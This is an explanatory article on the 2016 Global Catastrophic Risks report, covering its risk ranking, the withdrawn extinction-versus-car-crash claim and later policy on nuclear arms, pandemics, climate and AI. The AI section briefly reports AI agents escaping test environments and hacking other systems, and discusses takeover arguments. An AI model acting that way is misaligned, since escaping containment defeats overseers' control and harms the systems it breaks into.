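# The Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 report and its governance recommendations

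## What the report is, and how likely it said a catastrophe was

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* is a report of about a hundred pages on events that could kill a tenth of humanity, and on what governments and international bodies should do about them. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, and the Global Priorities Project, a policy research group with ties to Oxford, published it in late April 2016. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar, John Halstead and Stefan Schubert of the Global Priorities Project wrote it with Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the press coverage concerned one sentence, which compared the chances of dying in a human extinction event and in a car crash, and which had to be corrected within days.

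Laszlo Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-Swedish financier, started the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. Two years earlier he had written a book that assessed global dangers with the same approach to risk he used in managing his own portfolio. Skeptical Science's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post on the report, gives the basic formula for risk as the damage an event could do multiplied by its probability, so a very unlikely event can still be a large risk if the damage is large enough. Before the 2016 report, the foundation had published *12 Risks with infinite impact*, a survey of extreme risks by Pamlin and Armstrong (2015). It now concentrates on climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids.

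The two Oxford bodies did not last as long. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024) called his account of its work, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph. According to the institute, the Global Priorities Project was a joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. The project later released *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* ("the 2017 report" from here on), which the same five authors wrote with Haydn Belfield. Finland's foreign ministry paid for it.

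Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 covers each risk's effects and likelihood, how the risks affect one another, what could reduce them and who should act. It groups the risks by type. Ongoing risks, mainly natural pandemics and nuclear war, could strike in any year. Emerging risks look small now but will probably grow. They include extreme climate change, engineered pathogens, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate to counter warming) and AI. Exogenous risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, arise regardless of what people do.

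### A tenth of humanity

*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event or process that would kill about a tenth of the world's population (roughly 740 million people in 2016) or have a comparable impact. The threshold is a convention, and the foundation no longer uses it. Its current page, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, applies the term to anything that can threaten the lives of a large part of humanity on several continents.

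Existential risk is a narrower category, covering the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. RAND (2024) made the same distinction in its assessment of such risks for the US government. The distinction is especially important for this report because its most famous number is about extinction, while its subject is the death of a tenth of humanity.

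Very little in recorded history reaches the one-tenth line. Robinson Meyer went through the report's examples for The Atlantic in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), and only two events of the past two thousand years qualified, both of them outbreaks of plague. The Plague of Justinian killed 25 to 33 million people in 541 and 542, or 13–17% of everyone then alive. The Black Death of the 1340s killed more than 10%. The influenza of 1918 killed between 2.5% and 5%, so it falls short, and so do both world wars, at about 1% and 3%. Farquhar told Meyer there was some evidence for treating the First World War and the influenza as one catastrophe, which would still have killed only about 6%. (Some coverage got this wrong. Gizmodo gave the 1918 influenza a toll of 10%, which would have put it on the list.)

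The death toll of the Justinianic Plague, one of the two qualifying events, is also less certain than the report's percentages suggest. *The Justinianic Plague* (2019), a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, compared written accounts with papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen, and concluded that earlier scholars had exaggerated the deaths. Those scholars had mostly accepted that the plague killed between a quarter and a half of the Mediterranean population. The historian Peter Sarris has since defended the older view using ancient texts and genetic evidence. The dispute remains unresolved, and if the sceptics are right, only one event in history clearly meets the report's definition of a global catastrophe.

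### The ranking

Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 summarizes its assessment in a grid. One axis shows how likely each risk is to strike in the next five years. The other separates the risks into two groups, which ScienceAlert described as high-risk and low-risk. Natural pandemics are in the top right corner, with nuclear war and engineered pandemics beside them on the more likely side. The report rates extreme climate change, disruption from AI and a geoengineering failure as serious but less likely within five years. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and unknown risks make up the low-risk group.

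These ratings are relative, so a risk with a "higher" likelihood is more likely than an asteroid impact, but its likelihood could still be small. The evidence behind the ratings also varies a great deal between risks.

The report could use historical frequencies to estimate the risk of natural pandemics. According to Big Think's *What's Going to Kill You?* (2016), which quotes it at length, the report cites the British government's National Risk Register, which gives a chance of between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 that a pandemic would kill up to 1% of the UK population within five years. That probability is high, but the death rate is at most a tenth of the 10% needed to count as a global catastrophe. The report also notes ten influenza outbreaks in the past 300 years, none of which killed more than 5% of the world's people. The case for a pandemic that kills 10% therefore rests on the two old plagues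 and the assumption that the worst outbreaks follow the same relationship between size and frequency as ordinary ones.

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so the report's ranking of the risk rests on near misses and arsenals. In a HuffPost article on the day of release, Farquhar cited President Kennedy's odds for the Cuban Missile Crisis, "Between one in three and even". The report adds that in 1995 Russian systems mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an attack, and Boris Yeltsin had the nuclear suitcase open in front of him. It also counts 4,760 American and 4,300 Russian warheads and cites a model in which 4,000 detonations put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the air and cool the planet by 8°C. These facts don't give a probability for the next five years, but they make it easy to accept that the risk is higher than that of an asteroid impact.

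Engineered pandemics don't fit neatly into the categories of *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. The report classes them as an emerging risk, meaning one that is small at present, but also places them among the more likely events of the next five years. Because there are no historical cases to count, that placement has to rest on judgement about biotechnology, which, according to the report, could produce pathogens far more damaging than natural ones.

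The report puts climate change on the less likely side of its grid because the grid covers only five years. Extreme warming takes many decades, so almost none of the risk falls within that period. Farquhar told Meyer that climate models gave more than a 3% chance of six to ten degrees of warming even if the world cut emissions quickly, and about 10% on a more plausible path. Those probabilities are higher than anyone could defend for most of the grid, and over a century climate change would probably have been on the more likely side. Big Think called climate change the biggest threat and nuclear war the second biggest, which does not match the report's five-year grid. AI and geoengineering are also on the less likely side because neither, in 2016, had capabilities or deployments that could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity by 2021.

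Only the exogenous risks have long-run frequencies for roughly the right kind of event. Gizmodo put the odds of an asteroid strike at about 1 in 1,250 per century and the interval between supervolcanic eruptions at 30,000 to 50,000 years. Over five years, the odds are about 1 in 25,000 for the asteroid and between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the eruption. The catch-all entry for unknown risks has no frequency. Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 includes it on the grounds that nobody in the early twentieth century could have foreseen nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and that the next leading risk may be just as unforeseeable.

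Some press coverage made the report's five-year window sound like a forecast. The Daily Mail's headline, which Skeptical Science reproduces, said killer robots, asteroids or pandemics "could wipe out humanity in the next five years". Gizmodo told its readers that any of the catastrophes could happen in that time, which is literally true, since few events have a probability of exactly zero. But the report used five years only as a common period for comparing risks. Farquhar told Meyer that he and his colleagues expected none of the events in any given ten-year period: "They might—but, on balance, they probably won't". The Daily Mail's headline also changed the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of everyone, and two of its three examples came from the less likely side of the grid. *These Are The Biggest Threats To The Future Of Humanity* (Davis, 2016) stayed closer to the report's meaning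 by separating threats that could arrive at any time from those that may become significant later.

### Extinction and car crashes

The report devoted a full page to two sentences in large type. It said that the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, had "suggested" a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. It then said that, "if this estimate is correct", human extinction is over five times likelier than a road accident to be what kills a typical person.

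At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year and a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, of surviving a century. That leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction within the century, a figure many of the articles repeated. For road deaths, Meyer converted an American rate of 1 in 9,395 a year to 1 in 120, or 0.83%, over a lifetime. (*Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die* (Geier 2016), in Fortune, mistakenly gives 1.2%.) Meyer's conversion implies a lifetime of about 78 years, over which a 0.1% annual extinction risk adds up to 7.5%.

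Dividing 7.5% by 0.83% gives nine, so the American road-death rate does not produce "five times". Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 probably used a different rate. A ratio between five and six requires 17 to 20 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, and Meyer's figure is below 11. A world average might well fit, since roads in most poorer countries are deadlier than American ones, and the report refers to "a typical person". Meyer wrote "the average American" but kept the "five times", so his article paired an American death rate with a ratio that probably came from a global one. This mismatch doesn't weaken the comparison much, and if anything "five times" is too low for Americans.

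The serious problem was the 0.1%. Stern needed a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future costs and benefits. They commonly discount the future because people prefer to have good things sooner, but Stern thought this an unethical reason to give less weight to the welfare of people not yet born. The only reason he accepted was that they might never exist because something had wiped out humanity first, and he set the chance of that at 0.1% a year. Welfare a century from now then counts for about 90% as much as welfare today. At a rate of 1.5% it would count for 22%, and the case for spending heavily on the climate now would look much weaker.

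Stern needed the number for a model and did not arrive at it by studying wars, diseases or asteroids. It also gives a strange result as a forecast. If extinction had a fixed 0.1% chance every year, humanity's odds of lasting another 10,000 years, about as long as farming has existed, would be worse than 1 in 20,000.

A critic on Tumblr pointed out what Stern had done. *The end is nigh!* (Cook 2016) identifies the critic as a mathematician and quotes them as saying that the institute "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". The fullest account of what followed is *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant. The body of the report said only that Stern "suggested" the figure, which Sandman thought was technically accurate but misleading. Elsewhere the report made clear that nobody can robustly estimate the annual risk of extinction.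 But the full-page display called the figure "this estimate", and Meyer then based his article on the number without the "if".

Farquhar worded the comparison more carefully in HuffPost on release day than the display page did. He made it depend on whether Stern was "right to use" a 0.1% risk, which fairly describes what Stern did with that figure.

The Global Priorities Project published an errata post that linked to the criticism and accepted its substance. The authors conceded that they had borrowed a modelling assumption and should have said so more clearly. They and their critic still disagreed about how far the distortion was deliberate. They also asked The Atlantic for a correction, and the magazine rewrote the online text and added a note admitting that it had presented a modelling assumption as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The note gave the assumption as a .01 chance per year,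 which Sandman pointed out was a new mistake, since 0.1% is .001.

Sandman did not think the episode unusual. In 2004 a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran a set of assumptions through a program for modelling influenza and got 2 to 7.4 million hypothetical deaths, which the media reported as the agency's prediction for bird flu. Such errors also usually persist after they are corrected. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a later post on a forum for effective altruists, still describes the Stern Review as "estimating" the probability of extinction.

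Sandman also thought the main argument survived. People wear seat belts although they know that any one drive will almost certainly end safely, so a low probability is no reason to ignore a catastrophe that would kill hundreds of millions. Farquhar had made the same point to Meyer with airbags. This seems right, since the argument only needs the probability to be more than negligible, not 0.1% in particular. But the report could no longer support any claim about the size of the risk. "Worth some precaution" is a much weaker claim than "five times as dangerous as driving", and a finance ministry deciding how much to spend would want to know which is true.

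A rough substitute can be calculated from the report's own historical examples. Two events in about two thousand years is a rate of 0.1% a year, the same as Stern's figure, but for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity or somewhat more. Someone alive during such an event has perhaps a 10–17% chance of dying in it. Multiplying the two gives an annual risk of 0.010% to 0.017%, which is about the same as an American's risk of dying on the road, or a little above it. Without the Plague of Justinian, the result falls by half or more. Two data points from before modern medicine are weak evidence, and they leave out nuclear weapons and other later inventions. Still, the record of past plagues makes "roughly as likely as a car crash" a defensible description of catastrophes of this size. It does not support a ratio of five, and it is not evidence about the risk of extinction.

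### What anyone can know about these odds

Later reviewers have mostly moved away from single numbers. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article from Cambridge University Press, sets out experts' judgements of likelihood where they exist and warns of "deep uncertainty" and methodological problems throughout the field. The basic difficulty, as Sandman mentioned, is that humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency to count. Geologists can estimate how often asteroid impacts and eruptions happen, but not how many people they would kill. Whether a given impact or eruption would kill a tenth of humanity, or everyone, depends on how well people could feed themselves afterwards, and nobody has good models of that.

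Adding up the separate risks is also difficult because one catastrophe can cause another. For example, a pandemic might bring down the government of a nuclear-armed state, and someone might then use its weapons. If one researcher counts the deaths under pandemics and another counts them under nuclear war, a total that draws on both will count them twice. The total could also omit these deaths if each researcher assumes the other has counted them.

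For the newer technologies, there is little basis for estimating the risk except asking people. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6, or about 0.18% a year if the risk is constant. Both figures are higher than the withdrawn 9.5%, and their rough agreement is weak evidence because the people making such guesses read each other's work. The estimates are honest reports of what informed people believe, but there is no record to check them against.

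Governments have begun to use such estimates anyway. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister cited Ord's 1 in 6 while making the economic case for taking extinction seriously. The lecture defines extinction as "the complete loss of our species". Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse that leaves survivors who can never recover, so his odds of extinction alone must be lower than 1 in 6.

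## Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change: the recommendations and what followed

The report's advice on its three most familiar risks did not depend on the withdrawn 0.1% figure. Farquhar wrote in HuffPost on the day of release that nuclear states should keep shrinking their stockpiles, health bodies should plan for much worse pandemics, and every country should do more about its emissions. Ten years on, there is very little sign that any government acted because of the report. Where governments did act, other causes usually explain it better.

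### Nuclear war

Blast, fire and radiation alone probably wouldn't kill a tenth of humanity. The report estimated that a war between major powers would initially kill "tens or hundreds of millions" (quoted in International Business Times). Killing a tenth would probably take a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises above the rain that would otherwise wash it out and absorbs sunlight for years. The ground would cool, the ozone layer would thin and harvests would fail, even in countries that had not been attacked. The Global Priorities Project's follow-up report, *Existential Risk* (2017), said that 8°C of cooling from 4,000 weapons would make it impossible to grow food crops for four or five years, with perhaps some survivors in Australia and New Zealand. It also cited models in which only 100 weapons put two billion people at risk of starvation, but cautioned that this might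 be pessimistic.

The near misses are evidence about how likely such a war is. Kennedy's odds referred to the crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The 1995 false alarm was caused by a four-stage research rocket launched from Andøya in Norway, when there was no dispute under way, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Chatham House has since studied this incident and two scares from 1983 to learn about human judgement in nuclear decisions.

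Smaller stockpiles would do little to reduce the danger from false alarms. A radar crew can misread a rocket whether its country has 500 warheads or 5,000, and how quickly leaders think they have to decide probably matters more. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearly count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

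Farquhar wrote that the international community should continue its policy of non-proliferation and that the nuclear states should keep reducing their stockpiles, because fewer weapons per country would lower the maximum harm from an exchange. Reductions do lower it, but in nuclear-winter models the harm falls much more slowly than the number of weapons. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published estimates of famine after wars of different sizes in the journal *Nature Food*. They assumed that international trade in food stops, and estimated how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. *Nuclear Famine* (2022), from the doctors' disarmament group IPPNW, summarizes this line of work for general readers.

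| War | Weapons | Smoke (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| US–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Between the last two rows, the number of weapons rises almost 18-fold and the number of people without food about 2.6-fold, though the comparison is rough because the two wars have different targets. The number without food passes a tenth of humanity somewhere between 100 and 250 weapons of about the size that destroyed Hiroshima. India and Pakistan together have more than 300 warheads. If the models are right, the reductions since the Cold War have done almost nothing to limit the worst possible famine,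 and halving today's arsenals wouldn't do much either. The cap would begin to limit it only at a few hundred warheads for the whole world. Even then, a country with few warheads has more reason to aim them at cities, where most of the smoke would come from.

The models may well overestimate the smoke. Ossoff (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists a few months after the report, noted that the usual figure of 5 million tonnes assumes that the fuel in a city rises in proportion to its population. According to a 2010 US government report, firestorms are also far less likely in modern American cities, which contain less combustible material per unit of area. If the sceptics are right, most deaths would come from the weapons themselves. The number of weapons would then matter more, which would strengthen Farquhar's argument, but the war might no longer be large enough to count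 as a global catastrophe by the report's definition. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, had no doubt that it would count, but considered both its likelihood and its consequences highly uncertain. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, found that such consequences had remained "only incidental" to nuclear policy for forty years.

Farquhar put the reduction so far at "over 60,000 to less than 10,000". This is correct for usable American and Russian warheads, which are the ones that matter for his argument. The report's counts for the two countries, which exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, add up to 9,060. On the same basis, the two countries had about 63,000 in 1986. Robock and Brian Toon gave a world total of about 15,000 for January 2017 in a research proposal to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but that total includes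 retired warheads.

Most of the reduction in the world's nuclear warheads since 2016 came from scrapping weapons that were already out of service. The total has fallen to 12,187, of which SIPRI counts 9,745 as usable. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads, or roughly 8,100. That is about 1,000 fewer than they held in 2016, but other countries' growing arsenals have offset around half of the drop. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, North Korea has perhaps 60, and President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March 2026. The number of usable warheads is now rising, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put it about 130 above the estimate for January 2025.

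New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, has also ended. It was signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign that he replied before the deadline. He then rejected the offer and asked for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did, as Isachenkov (2026) reported in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. This is a statement of intent,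 and neither country can inspect the other's arsenal.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds yet to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient", because the same three countries, with France and Britain, had made a stronger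 one in 2022. The association wants all five countries to freeze the size of their forces while talks begin.

Non-proliferation has held up better, at least by the crudest measure, since the same nine countries have nuclear weapons now as in 2016. But the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The treaty dates from 1968 and the big reductions in nuclear stockpiles from the late 1980s and 1990s, so neither resulted from the report. The nuclear states have mostly done the opposite of what it advised on stockpiles.

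### Pandemics

A natural disease could kill a tenth of humanity if it spread like influenza and killed like Ebola. The report said that this combination is rare but possible, and gave the H5N1 bird flu virus as an example. The influenza of 1918 infected perhaps a third of the world, and Ebola kills about half of the people who catch it, so a virus with both properties would kill about one person in six. H5N1 has killed nearly half of the roughly 1,000 people with confirmed infections since 2003, though doctors surely miss many mild cases and the virus doesn't yet pass easily between people.

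There is some reason to think that nature rarely produces such a virus. A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread, so evolution tends to favour milder strains. The Global Priorities Project made this point in 2017, and added that scientists attribute only 31 of the 833 recorded species extinctions since 1500 to infectious disease. It concluded that a natural pandemic was very unlikely to cause human extinction. One could still kill a tenth of humanity, as the old plagues did, and engineered pathogens might not face the same trade-off between killing quickly and spreading.

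Farquhar recommended that the World Health Organization (WHO), national governments and "other bodies" do more planning for "especially bad global pandemics", meaning ones that could kill very large numbers of people. The problem with existing plans, according to the 2017 report, was that most covered modest outbreaks and most covered a single country.

COVID-19, the worst pandemic in a century, appeared in December 2019, less than four years after the report and within its five-year window. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, or about 0.19% of the world's population. Later estimates through the end of 2023 are nearer 27 million, or about 0.35%. To count as a global catastrophe in the report's sense, the pandemic would have had to kill around 780 million people, 29 to 52 times as many. The death toll fits the British risk register's forecast of up to 1%, but the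 register gave such a wide range of odds that the forecast would have been hard to disprove.

COVID-19 is a better test of the recommendations than of the probability estimates, and the results are mixed. Britain had planned for a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. By 2023, about 0.34% of its people had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates, a third of the register's upper figure. The official inquiry nevertheless concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had expected influenza and focused mainly on coping with the deaths, and much less on stopping the virus from spreading. Planning for a higher death toll would not have corrected this. The 2017 criticism that countries planned separately is better supported, since governments competed for masks and then for vaccines.

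The main international response is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. It commits countries to strengthen surveillance, protect health workers, spread research and manufacturing across more regions, and set up a supply network for emergencies. Under its most contested part, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would in return make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. The text explicitly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

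The agreement had no legal force when the assembly adopted it. Negotiators still had to write an annex on how the exchange would work, which the assembly wanted in time for its May 2026 meeting. No country can sign until the assembly has adopted that annex, and sixty must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States stayed out of the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026, so one of the largest makers of vaccines will be outside the system even if the agreement takes effect.

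The WHO Pandemic Agreement only partly follows the 2016 report's advice. It requires national plans but doesn't specify how severe an outbreak they must cover, and specifying that was the point of the recommendation. Governments decided to negotiate the agreement in December 2021, during a pandemic that had killed millions, which is enough to explain the decision without the report.

### Climate change

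Global Catastrophic Risks 2016 considered it unlikely that the most probable levels of warming would kill a tenth of humanity. Its main concern was the tail of the distribution, roughly six degrees or more, at which it expected the planet to become "dramatically less habitable". Warming could reach that level if countries emit more than they planned, or if the climate responds more strongly to each tonne than the models predict, for example because thawing permafrost releases methane. Delay makes both risks worse, because by the time the damage is obvious, much more of it is already on the way. The Global Priorities Project gave a lag of 25 to 50 years between emissions and the warming they cause, and expected 40% of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide to remain in the air a thousand years later.

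Researchers have worked out in much less detail how six degrees of warming could kill hundreds of millions of people than how smoke from a nuclear war could cause famine. The 2017 report suggested that about seven degrees might cause conflict and instability on a dangerous scale, but called this extremely uncertain. It stated with more confidence that eleven or twelve degrees would devastate farming and leave most of the planet uninhabitable.

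The report took its odds from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who gave about a 10% chance of six degrees of warming and 3% of ten degrees on a medium-high emissions path. The 10% figure matches Farquhar's in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*.

John Halstead, who co-wrote the 2016 report, later gave a much lower estimate. On current policies he expected about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, with a 1 in 20 chance of more than 3.5°C and a chance "well below 1%" of more than 6°C, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. His central estimate is close to the United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 projection of 2.8°C under current policies, which was down from 3–3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement ten years earlier.

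The outlook has improved, but by less than the fall from 10% to under 1% suggests, because part of that fall comes from comparing different periods. Wagner and Weitzman estimated eventual warming, which takes centuries to arrive in full, while Halstead's figures stop at 2100. On the emissions path Halstead used, greenhouse gases level off at a heating effect equal to about 1.2 doublings of carbon dioxide. Eventual warming would then reach six degrees only if the climate warms by about 5°C or more per doubling. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left roughly a 5% chance of that. So if concentrations stayed at that level for centuries, the chance of six degrees would be about half the old estimate. It would be lower if emissions reached zero and concentrations began to fall.

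In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) disagree with the more relaxed reading for another reason. They argue that even moderate warming might lead to catastrophe if it set off wars or food crises in already fragile societies, so their objection doesn't depend on six degrees of warming being likely. They call climate-driven collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic" and want more research on the worst cases.

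The report said that all nations should "implement and improve mechanisms for emissions abatement". The standard mechanisms put a price on emissions through a tax or through permits that companies can trade. More tentatively, the report said that developed nations "could commit" to a ban on new coal plants that don't capture and store their carbon dioxide.

Carbon taxes and permit schemes covered about 13% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2016 and 28% in 2025, according to the World Bank. Much of the increase came from China's national permit market. Most carbon prices are still too low to close many power stations.

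Rich countries have almost stopped planning coal plants, with or without a formal ban. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power stations, counted 142 coal proposals in the mostly rich countries of the OECD in 2015 and five in 2024. But by then most coal plants were being built elsewhere, where a ban limited to developed nations would not have applied. China alone started up about 78 gigawatts of new coal power in 2025, more than India had added in a decade. Some of these plants may run only part of the time, as backup for wind and solar, so the extra emissions could be smaller than the capacity implies.

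Here too, governments had acted before the report gave its advice. Britain had effectively banned new coal plants without carbon capture in the Energy Act of 2013, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued a rule in 2015 that required partial capture at new ones. Cheap gas, and then cheap wind and solar power, did at least as much as these rules to end coal plant construction in both countries. Britain closed its last coal plant in 2024. In 2025, the EPA proposed repealing all its greenhouse gas limits for power plants.

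## AI and other emerging technologies: the recommendations and what followed

Farquhar grouped AI, synthetic biology and geoengineering together in HuffPost because none of them had caused a catastrophe that people could learn from. He therefore advised policymakers to "work with researchers closely" to understand the technologies, and to "lay the groundwork for planned adaptive risk regulation", meaning rules with scheduled reviews and data collection, so that officials can revise them as they learn more. Governments have since done a fair amount of both for AI, less for engineered pathogens and very little for geoengineering.

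### What the report said about AI

According to the 2016 report, AI "could cause massive disruption", but only "in the longer run" (quoted in International Business Times). The main concern was a system that could outcompete people, especially "if its goals don't match with what humanity's values are" (quoted by Davis). Such a system wouldn't need to be hostile. It could complete an assigned task in a destructive way that its designers didn't foresee, and be too capable for anyone to stop. The Global Priorities Project's 2017 report added that AI could also make other dangers worse by upsetting the balance of power between states or by helping someone build another dangerous technology.

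AI placed low in the five-year ranking because it was still narrow in 2016. The 2017 report gave chess and searching data as examples of what it did better than people. Gizmodo thought even that ranking probably overstated the danger for the next five years. Those five years ended in spring 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT, without an AI catastrophe. The 2016 report was right about this, but almost any forecast would have been.

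For its longer-run forecast, the 2017 report relies on a 2014 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 75% chance that superintelligence (AI better than people at all relevant intellectual tasks) would follow within 30 years. Multiplying the two gives at least a 37% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The report warns that the sample was small and probably biased, and concludes only that people should take the possibility seriously.

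### The 2014 brief and the 2015 survey

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief that Cotton-Barratt co-wrote, put more weight on who would control AI. Software can run faster than a brain, and its owner can copy and edit it, so the brief's authors thought that AI might go quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. A country that got there first could gain "a decisive strategic advantage over all others". They cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 10% chance within two decades of AI that could do most human jobs, and a 50% chance by 2050. Researchers also gave a 7% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. (The brief dates the survey to 2012 but its footnote points to a report from 2011, so a reader would have had trouble checking the numbers.)

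Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the AI chapter in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 survey of twelve risks, thought AI was unique in being more likely to cause extinction than a smaller disaster. He reasoned that an AI would turn on people only if it expected to win, and that one able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors. The survey's probabilities reflect this. It gave synthetic biology a 1% chance over the next century of causing a disaster big enough to set off a collapse, but only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction or a collapse without recovery. It gave AI 0–10% for both. A range that starts at zero gives very little information about the size of the risk, and Armstrong called expert predictions about AI very unreliable.

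His argument assumes an AI that plans carefully and waits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. These agents acted even though they had no prospect of defeating humanity, so small AI disasters may well come before large ones. That would help regulators, who mostly learn from small disasters.

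The 2015 chapter also describes a model of an AI arms race, in which a team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Each team takes more risk than it would like because it fears a rival will finish first. The outcome is safer if there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. More surprisingly, it is also safer if the teams don't know how much progress the others have made. If the model is right, disclosure rules should send information about progress to regulators and keep it from competitors.

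These survey figures are now out of date, as are those from just after the report. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median estimate for when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing was 2057, later than the 2035–2050 of earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, reports a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and 10% for a bad one.

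AI forecasts in late 2026 differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, much like the researchers in the 2014 brief. The AI Futures Project (2026), in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expects that in 2027 AI will become able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The shorter forecasts probably deserve more weight than a simple average would give them. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that experts had expected too little progress and superforecasters even less.

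### Planned adaptive risk regulation

Under planned adaptive regulation, the regulator issues a first rule based on the available evidence, then collects data or pays for research on the points it was least sure about. The law sets a date for the regulator to review the rule and tighten it, loosen it or leave it alone, whereas most rules stay the same until someone has the votes to change them. The International Risk Governance Center's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016) covers a conference that applied the idea to natural hazards and self-driving cars. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* also called for "adaptive institutions".

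American limits on airborne particles show how rules can be revised over decades as evidence improves. In 1971 the EPA limited the total weight of dust in the air, because nobody knew which particles did the most harm. Congress required the agency in 1977 to review its air quality limits every five years with a panel of outside scientists. In 1987 the EPA began to count only particles smaller than 10 micrometres. Studies of American cities then linked deaths to even finer particles, and in 1997 the agency set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre for those under 2.5 micrometres. Industry disputed the studies, so the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

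The advantage is that the EPA could act in 1971 without waiting for the science and could later aim the rule at the particles that kill people. Companies also knew when the limits might change.

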